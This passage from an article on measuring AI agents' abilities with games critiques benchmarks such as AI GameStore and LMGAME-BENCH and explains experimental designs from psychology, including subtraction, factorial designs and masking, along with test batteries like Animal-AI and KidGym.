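Seven models played every game three times: two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini), two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the open models Qwen3-VL-32B and Llama 4 Maverick. The harness paused the games while the models decided what to do and gave them a scratchpad for notes.

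Because the games use different scoring systems, Ying and colleagues scaled the scores so that the human median in each game was 100. They raised any model score below 1 to 1, capped scores at 10,000 and took the geometric mean over all the games. The best model reached 8.5% of the human median.

The models' scores varied widely between games, so the geometric mean of about 8% isn't a typical score. In 30–40% of the games they made almost no progress, scoring below 1% of the human median. In most of the others they scored between 10% and 30%, and they beat the median person in a few easy ones. The geometric mean gives a lot of weight to the near-zero scores. For example, a model that scored 1 in 35 games and 25 in the other 65 would have a geometric mean of 8.1 and an ordinary average of 16.6. If the minimum score were 0.1 instead of 1, and the model got that minimum in the same 35 games,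 the geometric mean would be 3.6.

Ying and colleagues also grouped the games by ability, counting a game whenever its rating for that ability reached a chosen threshold. The models did worst in games that demanded memory, planning or world-model learning (working out unstated rules). A second analysis grouped the games by their single highest-rated ability:

| Highest-rated ability | Games | Models' score, as % of human median |
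|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| World-model learning | 3 | 4.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| Spatial-temporal coordination | 38 | 8.3 |
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Several abilities tied | 29 | 4.7 |

Little evidence supports the memory result. The average memory rating across the 100 games was 0.2, so at most ten games can have been rated 2 or more, and those games demanded other abilities too. The planning and world-model results also come from few games in the second analysis. Ying and colleagues call these group averages descriptive, since a model may fail a game because of a demand other than the game's highest-rated one.

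In Water Sort, the player pours coloured liquids between tubes until each tube holds one colour. The rating scale uses the game as an example of planning. GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour liquid onto a different colour, which the rules don't allow. In some cases, a model also called a half-full tube empty. A low score could therefore come from poor perception or a failure to learn from mistakes, even if the model could plan well from a correct description of the tubes.

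### Does the fall in scores show trouble combining abilities?

The models approached human scores only in games that demanded a lot of just one ability, and their scores fell sharply as more abilities were in high demand. Ying and colleagues conclude that success requires combining abilities as well as being competent in each one.

The product rule predicts a fall in performance as demands are added, even if integration causes no trouble. Suppose a person meets each demand with probability 0.9 and a model with probability 0.45. The model succeeds half as often as the person in a game with one demand, a quarter as often with two, and an eighth as often with three. Comparing models with people doesn't remove the effect, because the model's disadvantage multiplies with each added demand.

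Some of the fall may come from which abilities the games demanded, not only how many. Of the 70 games with one highest-rated ability, 56 were rated highest for visual processing or spatial-temporal coordination, the two groups where the models did best. Averaged across the groups in the table, weighted by size, the models scored about 8.7% on games with one highest-rated ability and 4.7% on games with several tied. But they did better on the tied games than on games dominated by planning or world-model learning.

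To test whether an agent has trouble combining abilities, researchers would need to measure each ability separately and then together, keeping the demands on each the same. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks that require only remembering a route and 70% of tasks that require only planning one. If failures are independent, it should solve about 56% of tasks that require both, and a result near that would give no sign of a separate problem with integration. If it solved only 30%, combining the abilities would be causing additional failures, for example because planning used memory the agent needed for the route. AI GameStore has no matching single-ability versions of its games, so its results could reflect either weak individual abilities or trouble combining them.

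### Results from later models

All seven models date from 2025. Ying and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the ten public games. It scored 12.5% of the human median, compared with 5.9% for Opus 4.5 in the standard harness. The model and the harness both changed, so the improvement could have come from either.

Other tests of newer models had mixed results. *AtariBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and others on 20 Atari games. Programs trained for a single game were available for 16 of these games and came first in 14. In *Game2Player* (2026), the strongest closed models made about 60% of the possible progress on its game tasks. The people in that study, who were playing for the first time, also fell far short of full marks, succeeding in 76.5% of attempts at the easy tasks but only 11.8% at the hardest.

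Models came closest to people in *Reason to Play*, where DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65% of its levels and the human players solved 75% of theirs. The setup removed several demands on the models. They received the objects' positions as text, kept the full history of the game in view and had no time limit, while people had to read the screen and had 60 seconds per level. The narrow gap is consistent with perception and speed holding models back in other games, but comparing *Reason to Play* with AI GameStore can't establish this because the two used different games and models.

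None of these studies reran AI GameStore's 100 games, so its 8.5% describes the models of 2025.

### What correlations with other tests can show

Another way to learn which abilities a game requires is to find other tests that rank models in the same order. *LMGAME-BENCH* tested 13 models on its games and compared the rankings of eight of them with their rankings on 20 other benchmarks. It measured agreement using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed.

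Sokoban's ranking was similar to those from mathematics and coding tests, and Ace Attorney's ranking was similar to one from a language test. The Tetris and 2048 rankings resembled those from puzzle tests, while the ranking from Candy Crush, a game about lining up matching sweets, resembled those from coding tests. The comparison excluded Super Mario Bros. because its results varied so much between runs.

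The paper then tries to predict the models' ranking in each game as a weighted sum of their rankings in five kinds of test. The last column gives the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

| Game | Language | Physics | Visual | Maths | Coding | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 0.93 |
| Tetris | 1.76 | 0.00 | 1.36 | 1.98 | 2.22 | 0.83 |
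| Ace Attorney | 3.39 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Candy Crush | 0.68 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 2.46 | 0.86 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 2048 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

*LMGAME-BENCH* concludes that each game tests a different blend of abilities. The high correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the method estimates five weights and a constant from only eight models. With so few models, an ordinary regression on five sets of random numbers would reach an average R² of 5/7, or an r of about 0.85. The published weights are all zero or positive, which suggests that the method ruled out negative weights and would therefore fit random numbers less well. Even so, adding a few models could change the weights considerably. For Tetris and Ace Attorney, the published r is identical to the constant in the same row,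 so one of the two numbers is probably a copying error.

Mathematics and coding tests best predicted the Sokoban ranking, but in a training experiment in the same paper, practice at Sokoban improved neither score. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a simple version of the game. Its score rose from 9.0 to 29.5 on a planning test about stacking blocks and from 9.0 to 17.6 on a simplified Tetris. Its mathematics score hardly changed, going from 89.5 to 89.0, and its coding score fell from 25.0 to 17.5. The mathematics score had little room to rise, but these results should make testers cautious about treating a correlation as evidence of a shared ability. Models that are good at coding may also be good at Sokoban because their developers trained them better in general.

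*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia et al., 2025) compared dialogue games with tests that each target one ability. It evaluated eight open models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Falcon3 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The games included Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain other words, and Private/Shared, in which a model must keep track of what another player already knows. The study also used two large question-and-answer benchmarks, MMLU and BBH, for comparison.

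They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the models two at a time. If P is the number of pairs that two tests put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

Logical reasoning correlated with MMLU (0.93) and BBH (0.86). Working memory had a statistically significant correlation with the game Private/Shared (0.62) but not with MMLU (0.50), and the researchers concluded that working memory matters more for games.

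Eight models make only 28 pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.50 means that 21 pairs agree and 7 disagree, and if two of those 7 agreed instead, tau would rise to 0.64. The difference between 0.50 and 0.62 is therefore too small to show that games depend more on working memory. The full comparison has 84 coefficients, and about four of them would pass the 5% threshold by chance if nothing were related.

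Scores on an instruction-following test had a correlation of 0.69 with scores on Private/Shared, slightly higher than the correlation for working memory. Models that follow instructions well may do better at both the game and the memory test. Momentè and colleagues used Kendall's tau because they had so few models, and they warn that the existing tests may not measure the intended abilities in language models. They call their comparison of social and emotional skills speculative.

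General quality could also explain AI GameStore's correlations. Ying and colleagues compared their ability scores with outside tests of similar abilities and found Spearman correlations from 0.66 to 0.90 across the seven models, with 0.70 for memory. But the overall ranking correlated at 0.94 with a general index of model intelligence, higher than any of the ability-specific correlations. If some models are better than others at nearly everything, most pairs of tests will rank them similarly, whatever abilities the tests measure.

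### An admission from "Reason to Play"

More models would make the correlations more reliable, but they wouldn't separate demands that occur together in every game. Botos and colleagues had this problem when they compared the internal states of language models with brain scans of 21 people who had learned the same kind of games. The language models' states predicted brain activity much better than those of game-playing agents trained from scratch. But Botos and colleagues acknowledge that no game in their set "isolates a single axis", so they can't attribute the match to any one ability.

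Even a small grid game can require several abilities. In Chase, the player catches birds that flee, which requires quick reactions and some idea of where the birds will go. If a fleeing bird touches the remains of one caught earlier, the remains turn into a predator, so the player must also discover this rule and plan the order of the catches. Helper requires finding routes, working out rules and predicting what a friendly character will do.

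Botos and colleagues recommend that future studies use pairs of games that differ in only one demand. For example, two games could be the same except that one requires the player to plan a route. They also suggest "lesion" games, which remove one demand from an existing game. For instance, a game that showed players all the rules at the start would still require planning, but players would no longer need to discover the rules.

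## Building task sets in which one ability varies

The paired games that Botos and colleagues recommend use a method more than 150 years old, in which researchers give the same agent both versions of a task and compare the results.

Suppose an agent stands in an arena and sees a reward at one of ten marked spots. In some task instances the reward stays in view. In others, ten screens drop, one in front of each spot, and the agent has to remember which screen hides the reward. In either case it waits for a minute, then travels to a spot by a short or a long route, and it gets only one try. These are invented success rates for such an agent:

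| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reward | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Hidden reward | 0.60 | 0.57 |

A tester can learn different things about the agent's memory from this table, depending on which cells they compare and what else changed between those cells.

### Subtraction

The simplest design uses only the short route. The version with the visible reward is the control task, because it keeps the arena, the wait and the distance but removes the need to remember. Hiding the reward lowers the success rate by 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Without the control task, the tester might attribute all of the agent's failures in the hidden version to memory, although the agent fails 5% of the time even when it can see the reward.

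In *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The Speed of Mental Processes", 1868), the Dutch physiologist Donders used subtraction to measure how long a decision takes. He counted twelve steps between a stimulus and a person's response, from the effect on the sense organ to the movement of the muscle, but could not time most of them separately. So he added a mental step and measured how much longer the whole sequence took.

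In one experiment, someone called out a vowel and Donders repeated it as fast as he could, while a stylus recorded both voices on a turning cylinder. He did this under three conditions:

| Task | What he had to do | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| a | Repeat a vowel he knew was coming | 201 ms |
| b | Repeat whichever vowel he heard | 284 ms |
| c | Repeat one particular vowel and ignore the others | 237 ms |

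Task c requires recognising the vowel but not choosing a response, so recognition should take c − a, or 36 ms. Task b requires both, so choosing should take b − c, or 47 ms.

Donders took precautions that still make sense for testing AI agents. He ran all three tasks on the same evening, in an order that spread any tiredness evenly across them. If a participant in task c answered even once when they should have kept silent, he rejected the whole series, because he could no longer be sure they had waited to recognise the vowel on the other trials.

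Subtraction works only if adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged, an assumption that psychologists call *pure insertion*. Donders knew that this kind of assumption could fail. Hermann von Helmholtz had estimated the speed of human nerves by stimulating the skin at two distances from the brain and attributing the whole difference in reaction time to the extra length of nerve. Donders objected that the brain might also take longer to process a stimulus at one place than at the other.

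His own tasks had a similar problem. In task c, a person can keep the expected vowel in mind and have their mouth ready to say it, which is impossible in task b. When Donders used written vowels instead of spoken ones, the extra time roughly doubled in task b but hardly changed in task c. He thought this was because people in task c could picture the letter in advance. If so, recognising a letter takes longer in task b than in task c, so b − c includes some recognition time as well as choice time.

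The hidden-reward test could go wrong in the same way. When the reward is in view, the agent can steer towards it and correct its mistakes as it goes. When the screens are down, it has to steer by other landmarks and walk round a screen at the end. The 0.35 would then partly reflect these extra demands on navigation. A better control task would keep the screens and put a flag above the one that hides the reward. The agent would still have to walk round a screen, but it wouldn't have to remember which one.

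### A graded series

A single subtraction shows that hiding the reward lowers the success rate, but not how much the agent can remember or for how long. To find out, the tester can raise one demand in steps. In the example, the wait before the agent may move could range from ten seconds to four minutes:

| Wait | Visible, short route | Hidden, short route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.95 | 0.90 |
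| 30 seconds | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1 minute | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 minutes | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 4 minutes | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The visible column shows that waiting alone doesn't lower the success rate. In the hidden column, success falls to half the control rate at a wait of about 90 seconds. This 90-second figure describes the agent's memory in seconds of waiting, and adding a thousand trials with short waits wouldn't change it.

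Burnell and colleagues draw such curves in their study of the Animal-AI competition. Ideally, a curve starts near complete success and falls to zero or the chance level, and the area under it measures the ability. They choose the demands from theory rather than from statistical patterns in the results. They suggest drawing each curve from instances that are easy in every other respect.

The competition's tasks weren't built for this purpose, and the data have gaps. Most rewards were between 20 and 35 units away, and none were at 5 to 10 or 45 to 50. Distant rewards were also more likely to be behind the agent (rank correlation 0.66). If success falls with distance, the cause might be the distance itself or the need to turn round and find the reward. A statistical model can sometimes separate these demands afterwards, but it is safer to build instances in which they vary independently.

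Using several steps also helps a tester notice when an agent changes its method. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, calls an experimental factor *unitary* if every change in its level affects the same mental operations and no others. Waiting time would not be unitary if a language model wrote down the reward's location only when the wait exceeded two minutes. Its success rate might then fall from 0.90 at ten seconds to 0.35 at two minutes and return to 0.90 at four. A tester who used only the ten-second and four-minute waits would see the same score at both and conclude that waiting makes no difference.

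### A factorial design

A factorial design combines every level of one demand with every level of another, as in the four-cell table. Saul Sternberg introduced this design to the study of mental steps in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) to get around the limitations of Donders's method. The experimenter makes existing steps easier or harder, rather than inserting a step as Donders did, and checks whether the effects interact.

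Suppose that a response requires two stages, A and B, one after the other. One factor, F, affects only the duration of A, and another, G, affects only the duration of B. The reaction time is then

RT = T_A(F) + T_B(G)

Two factors probably affect different processing stages if changing one adds the same amount of time whatever the level of the other. For example, blurring a picture might add 50 ms whether the response is easy or hard. If blurring instead adds 50 ms in one case and 120 ms in the other, at least one stage is probably sensitive to both factors.

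For success rates, the contributions of independent steps multiply instead. Sternberg cites work by Richard Schweickert, who found this pattern in the proportion of correct answers in several experiments. The tester should therefore compare ratios:

- short route: 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63
- long route: 0.57 / 0.90 ≈ 0.63

Hiding the reward multiplies the success rate by about 0.63 on both routes. We would expect this if remembering the spot and travelling to it are separate steps, and if hiding the reward affects only the remembering and route length affects only the travelling.

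Now suppose that the last cell were 0.30 instead of 0.57. Hiding the reward would multiply success by 0.63 on the short route but by 0.33 on the long one, probably because the agent has to remember the reward's location for longer on the long route. Route length would then be a confound, because it would also change the demand on memory. A tester who looked only at the hidden-reward tasks would see success fall from 0.60 to 0.30 and might conclude that the agent is bad at long routes, although its success falls by only 0.05 on them when the reward is visible.

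The tester could check this explanation by making the agent wait longer before taking the short route, so that the reward is out of sight for the same length of time on both routes. If success on the short route fell to about 0.32, the ratio would be 0.33 in both cases, and the delay would explain the difference. If success stayed at 0.60, something else about the long route would be interfering with memory. For example, the agent might be using the same limited memory to keep track of its turns.

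Even a perfect match between the ratios is limited evidence. Sternberg points out that such a test checks several assumptions at once: that the steps are separate, that their contributions multiply, and that success at one is uncorrelated with success at the other. If the prediction fails, the experimenter doesn't know which assumption was wrong, and if it holds, a different theory might have predicted the same result. Researchers still disagree about this kind of inference from reaction times. In 2011, Stafford and Gurney used models of a colour-naming task to argue that additive effects don't imply separate stages. Sternberg replied in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (2013), a commentary on what he saw as misconceptions.

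The four cells in the example can't show that success rates multiply rather than add. If the effects were additive, the last cell would be 0.90 + 0.60 − 0.95 = 0.55, which is close to 0.57. To tell the two rules apart, the tester would need a route that is much harder by itself. If success with a visible reward fell to 0.60 on that route, the expected success rate for the hidden version would be 0.38 under multiplication and 0.25 under addition.

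Some of these difficulties disappear if the tester has a separate measure for each step. Sternberg describes experiments by Seth Roberts in which rats learned to press a lever for food that became available a fixed time after a signal. On trials without food, the rats pressed fastest at about the time they expected it. When Roberts moved the food from 20 seconds to 40, the peak came 20 seconds later, but the peak rate hardly changed. When he raised the share of trials with food from 20% to 80%, the peak rate rose by 42 presses a minute, but the peak moved by only about a second. The two measures responded to different factors, which suggests that one process keeps time and another sets the rate of pressing.

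In the hidden-reward task, the tester could record both which screen the agent heads for and how directly it travels there. If hiding the reward affects only the choice of screen, and lengthening the route affects only how directly the agent travels, the tester has evidence that choosing and travelling are separate steps, without assuming that their effects multiply.

### Support

The opposite approach is to supply an ability and measure the gain. The harness might add a note to the agent's view saying which screen hides the reward. If this raised success on the short route from 0.60 to 0.94, forgetting must have caused most of the failures. If it raised success only to 0.62, the agent must have been failing for another reason, such as not knowing that it could walk round a screen. The Sokoban experiment with a text version of the board tested perception this way.

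The ratio is again the better comparison, because a weak step elsewhere limits the gain in points. If a second agent had the same memory but completed the short route only 20% of the time with the reward in view, a perfect note would raise its success with a hidden reward from about 13% to 20%. That is a gain of 7 points, compared with 35 for the first agent, but the note multiplies success by about 1.6 for both agents.

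Support can easily give the agent more help than the tester intended. For example, the memory addition in the Sokoban experiment included lessons written by another model. The tester can check for this by giving the agent the same note when the reward is visible, where it should make no difference. The tester can also replace it with an irrelevant note of the same length to see whether any extra text changes the agent's behaviour.

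*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used controls of this kind with Qwen3-VL 32B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Sixteen worked examples improved its counting. Examples from a different part of the same task, or with the question text removed, produced only part of that improvement. Comparing sixteen examples with none would therefore have exaggerated how much the model gained from the content of well-matched examples.

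In their framework for Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools. A support test instead keeps the model fixed and changes the harness, so a developer can see which addition to the harness would help.

### Double dissociation

The designs so far compare one agent's results on different tasks. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thinking, also compare patients with each other. Suppose a patient with damage in one region does badly at a memory task and normally at a navigation task. This doesn't prove that the tasks require different abilities, because the memory task may be harder. The evidence for different abilities is stronger if a second patient, with damage elsewhere, does badly at navigation and normally at memory. Researchers call this pair of results a *double dissociation*.

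The agent in the example scores 0.90 with a visible reward on the long route and 0.60 with a hidden reward on the short route. If another agent scored 0.55 and 0.88 on the same tasks, neither task could be harder for every agent. The two agents would have to differ in at least two ways.

Sternberg doubts that double dissociations help much in identifying the steps within a task. He cites Dunn and Kirsner's argument that the usual interpretation requires each task to depend on one process and not on the other, which researchers can rarely be sure of. He also reports claims that damaging an artificial neural network can produce a double dissociation even if the network has no separate modules, though other researchers argue that this happens only in fairly small networks.

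Research on sleep shows how comparing tasks can mislead. In a factorial experiment, Sanders and colleagues found that lack of sleep affected how people identified a stimulus but not how they chose a response. Researchers who compared sleepy people's results across many tasks concluded that sleepiness impairs all cognitive functioning. Sternberg suggests they may have concluded this because every task involves some perception. Nearly all games require perception too, so comparing results across games can mislead in the same way.

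### From a design to a working test

The first step is to define the ability as something the agent does, because "memory" is too vague to build a task around. For the example, a usable definition would be that the agent goes to where it last saw the reward, after the reward has been out of sight for a set time and with nothing in view to mark the place. This definition also makes clear that the test doesn't cover other kinds of memory, such as remembering rules or the order of events.

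The tester then lists everything else the task requires. The agent must see the reward, want it, understand that it still exists behind the screen, steer, go around obstacles and finish in time. Burnell and colleagues also list features that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the reward, because an agent whose success depends on them probably has a fault or is using a shortcut.

Some of these demands are easy to hold constant, since every instance can have the same reward size, lighting and time limit. The tester randomises the rest, including the hiding place and the direction the agent faces at the start. The tester should build each layout in all four versions, so that an awkward layout lowers the scores in every cell. If the agent learns between episodes, the versions should also come in mixed order, as in Donders's experiments.

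Chance levels need attention because the same score can reflect very different abilities. Suppose that an agent remembers the right screen with probability m and otherwise picks one of k screens at random. If it makes no mistakes in travelling, its success rate is

m + (1 − m)/k

A rate of 0.63 means that the agent remembers about 59% of the time if the task has ten screens, but about 26% of the time if it has two. A tester comparing these tasks would have to correct for this difference, so it is simpler to keep the number of screens the same.

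The visible and hidden versions should also take the same number of actions. Suppose the agent makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its actions. If the visible version takes 8 actions and the hidden version takes 12 because of the detour round the screen, success will fall from 0.92 to 0.89 even if the agent's memory is perfect. The control task with the flag avoids this problem.

A small pilot shows whether the scores leave room for differences. If an agent scores 0.02 in one cell and 0.03 in another, both scores are at the floor, and the tester can learn almost nothing about its ability by comparing them. The 0.95 in the example is close to the ceiling, so an easier route could hardly improve it. The tester can adjust the wait or the route until the scores in the important cells are somewhere in the middle. The pilot should use different layouts from the final test, or the tester may choose settings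 that happened to produce a striking result.

The last decision is how many episodes to run. If the true success rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate over n independent episodes is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.60 and n = 200, the standard error is about 0.035, so the measured rate will usually be between 0.53 and 0.67. This is accurate enough to measure the 0.35 drop caused by hiding the reward, which would have a margin of error of about 0.07.

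Detecting an interaction takes more data, because all four cells contribute to the uncertainty. Suppose the expected rate in the last cell is 0.57. With 200 episodes in each cell, the tester would almost certainly detect a difference if the true rate were 0.30, but only about a quarter of the time if it were 0.50. Detecting the smaller difference 80% of the time would take nearly 900 episodes per cell. Sternberg warns against concluding that a factor has no effect just because the data are too imprecise to reveal one, and recommends reporting how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

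These calculations assume that the episodes are independent. If an agent always makes the same moves in a given layout, repeating that layout 200 times gives the same result each time and counts as only one observation. The 200 episodes should therefore use many different layouts.

### Masking what players know about a game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used control versions of a game to study why people learn new games so much faster than AI agents did at the time. They suspected that people rely on prior knowledge, such as the fact that keys open doors. To test this, they redrew the game to remove one kind of information from its pictures, while keeping the layout, the goal and the shortest route the same.

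In the game, the player climbs platforms and ladders, collects a key and takes it to a door. Touching an enemy, jumping on spikes or falling off the bottom sends the player back to the start. The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than one. The players knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, with a limit of 30 minutes. The table shows averages.

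| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks, hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space filled with patterns like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
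| The same, with every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| All of this visual information masked | about 20 | about 40 | about 9 times the original |

Dubey and colleagues also changed the controls and the physics. Ladders that required alternating left and right presses raised the average time to 3.6 minutes. Turning the game on its side, or reversing the arrow keys, raised it to about 3 minutes.

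The players' routes help explain the effect of the plain blocks. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. They apparently no longer knew what the goal was, so they had to explore.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important knowledge is general: distinct objects are worth investigating, and things that look alike behave alike. This ranking holds, but the differences are much smaller than they appear from the total times, because the versions with the largest effects hide two kinds of information at once. The decoy version also uses plain blocks, so it should be compared with the plain-block version, which takes 4.3 minutes. Hiding which blocks are objects adds 3.4 minutes to that. Similarly, drawing every platform differently adds 2.9 minutes to the 4.7 of the version with filled space. Drawing the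 objects as plain blocks adds 2.5 minutes to the original game.

Four of the versions also form a factorial design. Masking the objects raised the time from 1.8 to 7.7 minutes, and masking the platforms and ladders raised it to 7.6. If these effects were additive, players would take 7.7 + 7.6 − 1.8 = 13.5 minutes with both masked. They took about 20 on average, so losing one kind of information seems to have made the other more valuable. The exact size of this interaction is uncertain, because many players gave up on the hardest version and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing.

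Another possible explanation for the results is that the new pictures were harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained an AI agent on masked versions of a simpler game. The agent started with no knowledge of keys or ladders, so masking should affect it only if the pictures themselves were harder to process. It took about as long with plain blocks, decoys or filled space as it did on the unmasked game. When similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many actions. They attribute this to the design of the agent's neural network, which treats similar patterns alike.

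This check supports their explanation for most of the masks, but not strongly. It used a different game and averaged only five successful runs per version, so the lack of a significant difference could hide a moderate effect. For the similarity mask, the check can't rule out that harder pictures slowed the human players too.

The 2018 study tested people because agents that learned from scratch had no such knowledge to mask, but models trained on large collections of pictures and text do have it. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) applied the method to a vision-language model that helps another agent learn. The model scores scenes from the agent's past play so that the agent can practise more on the useful ones. The researchers redrew only the pictures that the model saw, either swapping how objects looked (keys looked like lava, for example) or covering everything in abstract patterns.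 The agent's view and the rules stayed the same. Both changes slowed the agent's learning and lowered its final success rate, which had been almost perfect. The abstract patterns might have been hard for the model to make out, but the swapped objects were ordinary game pictures, so their effect is better evidence that the model relied on prior knowledge of keys and doors.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* masked parts of single pictures rather than parts of a game. When Qwen3-VL had sixteen worked examples, hiding the details that should determine the answer cut its accuracy by 21 to 30 percentage points on counting, colours and shapes. When it had no examples, hiding the cues that trigger its expectations from training changed its accuracy by at most 4.7 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the examples direct the model towards the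 relevant details. But the number of examples changed along with the type of mask, so testing both masks at both numbers of examples would make the comparison clearer.

No language model played the masked game itself in either study. A tester could give a model the original game and the plain-block version, then repeat the plain-block version with a note listing what each colour stands for. If the note restored the model's score, the model had needed the pictures to identify the objects. If the score stayed low, the model might have trouble seeing the blocks or using the note.

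## Test batteries made of small, controlled games

Designing matched versions of even one task takes a lot of work, and an ability profile needs tasks for several abilities. Researchers have therefore published *batteries*, ready-made sets of small games with the same controls, display and scoring. Most games in a battery target one or two abilities. Their scores are easier to interpret than scores from commercial video games, but other demands still affect them.

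### Animal-AI

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which introduced the arena used for fetch, points out that AI agents are usually tested on tasks identical or very similar to those they trained on. Animal-AI's tests are instead modeled on the controlled experiments that comparative psychologists use to probe what an animal can do.

In the 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, entrants had the arena and its building blocks but not the tests, so they had to invent their own training tasks. The tests came in ten categories:

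| Category | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Food retrieval | Reach a reward in an open arena |
| Preferences | Choose the better of several rewards |
| Obstacles | Get round or over barriers |
| Avoidance | Stay out of harmful zones |
| Spatial reasoning | Find a route, or work out where a reward must be |
| Robustness | Solve familiar problems when colours and shapes change |
| Internal models | Keep going after the lights go out |
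| Object permanence | Find a reward that has moved out of sight |
| Numerosity | Choose the place with more rewards |
| Causal reasoning | Use objects as tools to get a reward |

The arena, the agent's body and its controls are the same in every test. Researchers still use the competition's tests. For example, in *The Animal-AI Environment*, a later paper with the same main title, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) tested the learning agent Dreamer-v3 on all 900 tasks.

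In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), 52 children aged six to ten took some of the tests. The children and the agents did about equally well at basic navigation, and both did badly with tools, but the agents were much worse at detours and at finding hidden rewards. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which describes a related arena for an agent with limbs, reports that the best competition agents did significantly worse than a child in every category except food retrieval, internal models and numerosity.

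The similar results on basic navigation make it unlikely that poor navigation explains the whole gap between agents and children. But the agents also had much less relevant experience. A six-year-old has spent years walking round furniture and looking for lost toys, while an agent had only the experience its developers included in training. An agent that fails a detour task may be unable to learn detours, or its training may not have included any.

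Language models can be tested in the Animal-AI arena without special training. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (2024), Mecattaf and colleagues connected several of them to it, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models could complete some of the tasks, but children did better. The models had to write commands to move and turn, which meant converting a picture into distances and angles. A model could identify exactly where a reward was hidden and still miss it by turning too far.

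### Object permanence with its own control tasks

The 2019 tests cover ten kinds of problem, but none of them in much depth. O-PIAAGETS, a battery built in Animal-AI in 2022, concentrates on object permanence and has over 13,000 instances. Many of these are based on animal experiments in which the animal watches food disappear and then has to choose where to look for it.

The battery includes basic control tasks that check whether the agent can reach a visible reward and get past the same kinds of barriers. The many instances also help expose habits. An agent that always turns left will find half the rewards in a two-way choice, but all of those on the left and none on the right.

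The demand on memory is harder to remove, because an agent that understands that the reward still exists must also remember where it went. Shortening the delay reduces this demand but makes a shortcut more likely, since an agent that was already heading for the reward may reach it just by continuing in the same direction.

### Psychlab and bsuite

DeepMind released two early batteries for agents that learn by trial and error. Psychlab (2018) puts the agent in front of a virtual computer screen inside a 3D game. The screen shows classic laboratory tasks, such as finding a target among distractors or noticing a change, and the agent answers by looking at part of the screen, so it needs almost no navigation. An agent called UNREAL learned more quickly about large targets than small ones. Giving it a simple version of people's sharp central vision improved its results both in Psychlab and in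 ordinary 3D games, which showed that poor visual acuity had been lowering its scores on tasks meant to test other abilities.

The other battery, bsuite (2019), reduces each environment to a single problem in learning. In Deep Sea, for example, the agent moves down a grid one row at a time, going left or right at each step. Each move right brings a small penalty, but an agent that goes right every time gets a large reward at the end. With ten rows, random moves find the reward about once in 1,000 attempts, and with twenty rows about once in a million. The number of rows an agent can solve therefore gives a graded measure of how well it explores. The result depends on how long the agent trains, so it describes how an agent learns rather than what it can do once trained.

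### KidGym

In *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) present KidGym, a test battery for language models that can interpret images. They based it on the Wechsler scales, a widely used set of intelligence tests for children. They left out processing speed, because a model's response time depends largely on its size and hardware, and replaced it with "execution", the ability to follow simple instructions accurately.

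The twelve tasks take place on a small grid:

| Task | What the model has to do | Target abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Put items in the baskets named in the instructions | Execution |
| Selection | Pick out the items it saw before the task began | Memory |
| Sorting | Rank animals by a rule that may be false in real life | Learning |
| Maze | Use keys to open doors and reach a diamond | Planning |
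| Filling | Find the missing pieces of an animal picture | Perception reasoning |
| Puzzle | Find the missing pieces of an abstract pattern | Perception reasoning |
| Placement | Put an item on the opposite side from the one stated | Learning, perception reasoning |
| Counting | Collect an exact number of items from small piles | Perception reasoning, planning |
| Decode Maze | Solve a maze in which a displayed code matches keys to doors | Learning, planning |
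| Memory Maze | Solve a maze with the diamond hidden in one of several chests | Memory, planning |
| Memory Filling | Do the Filling task after the target picture disappears | Memory, perception reasoning |
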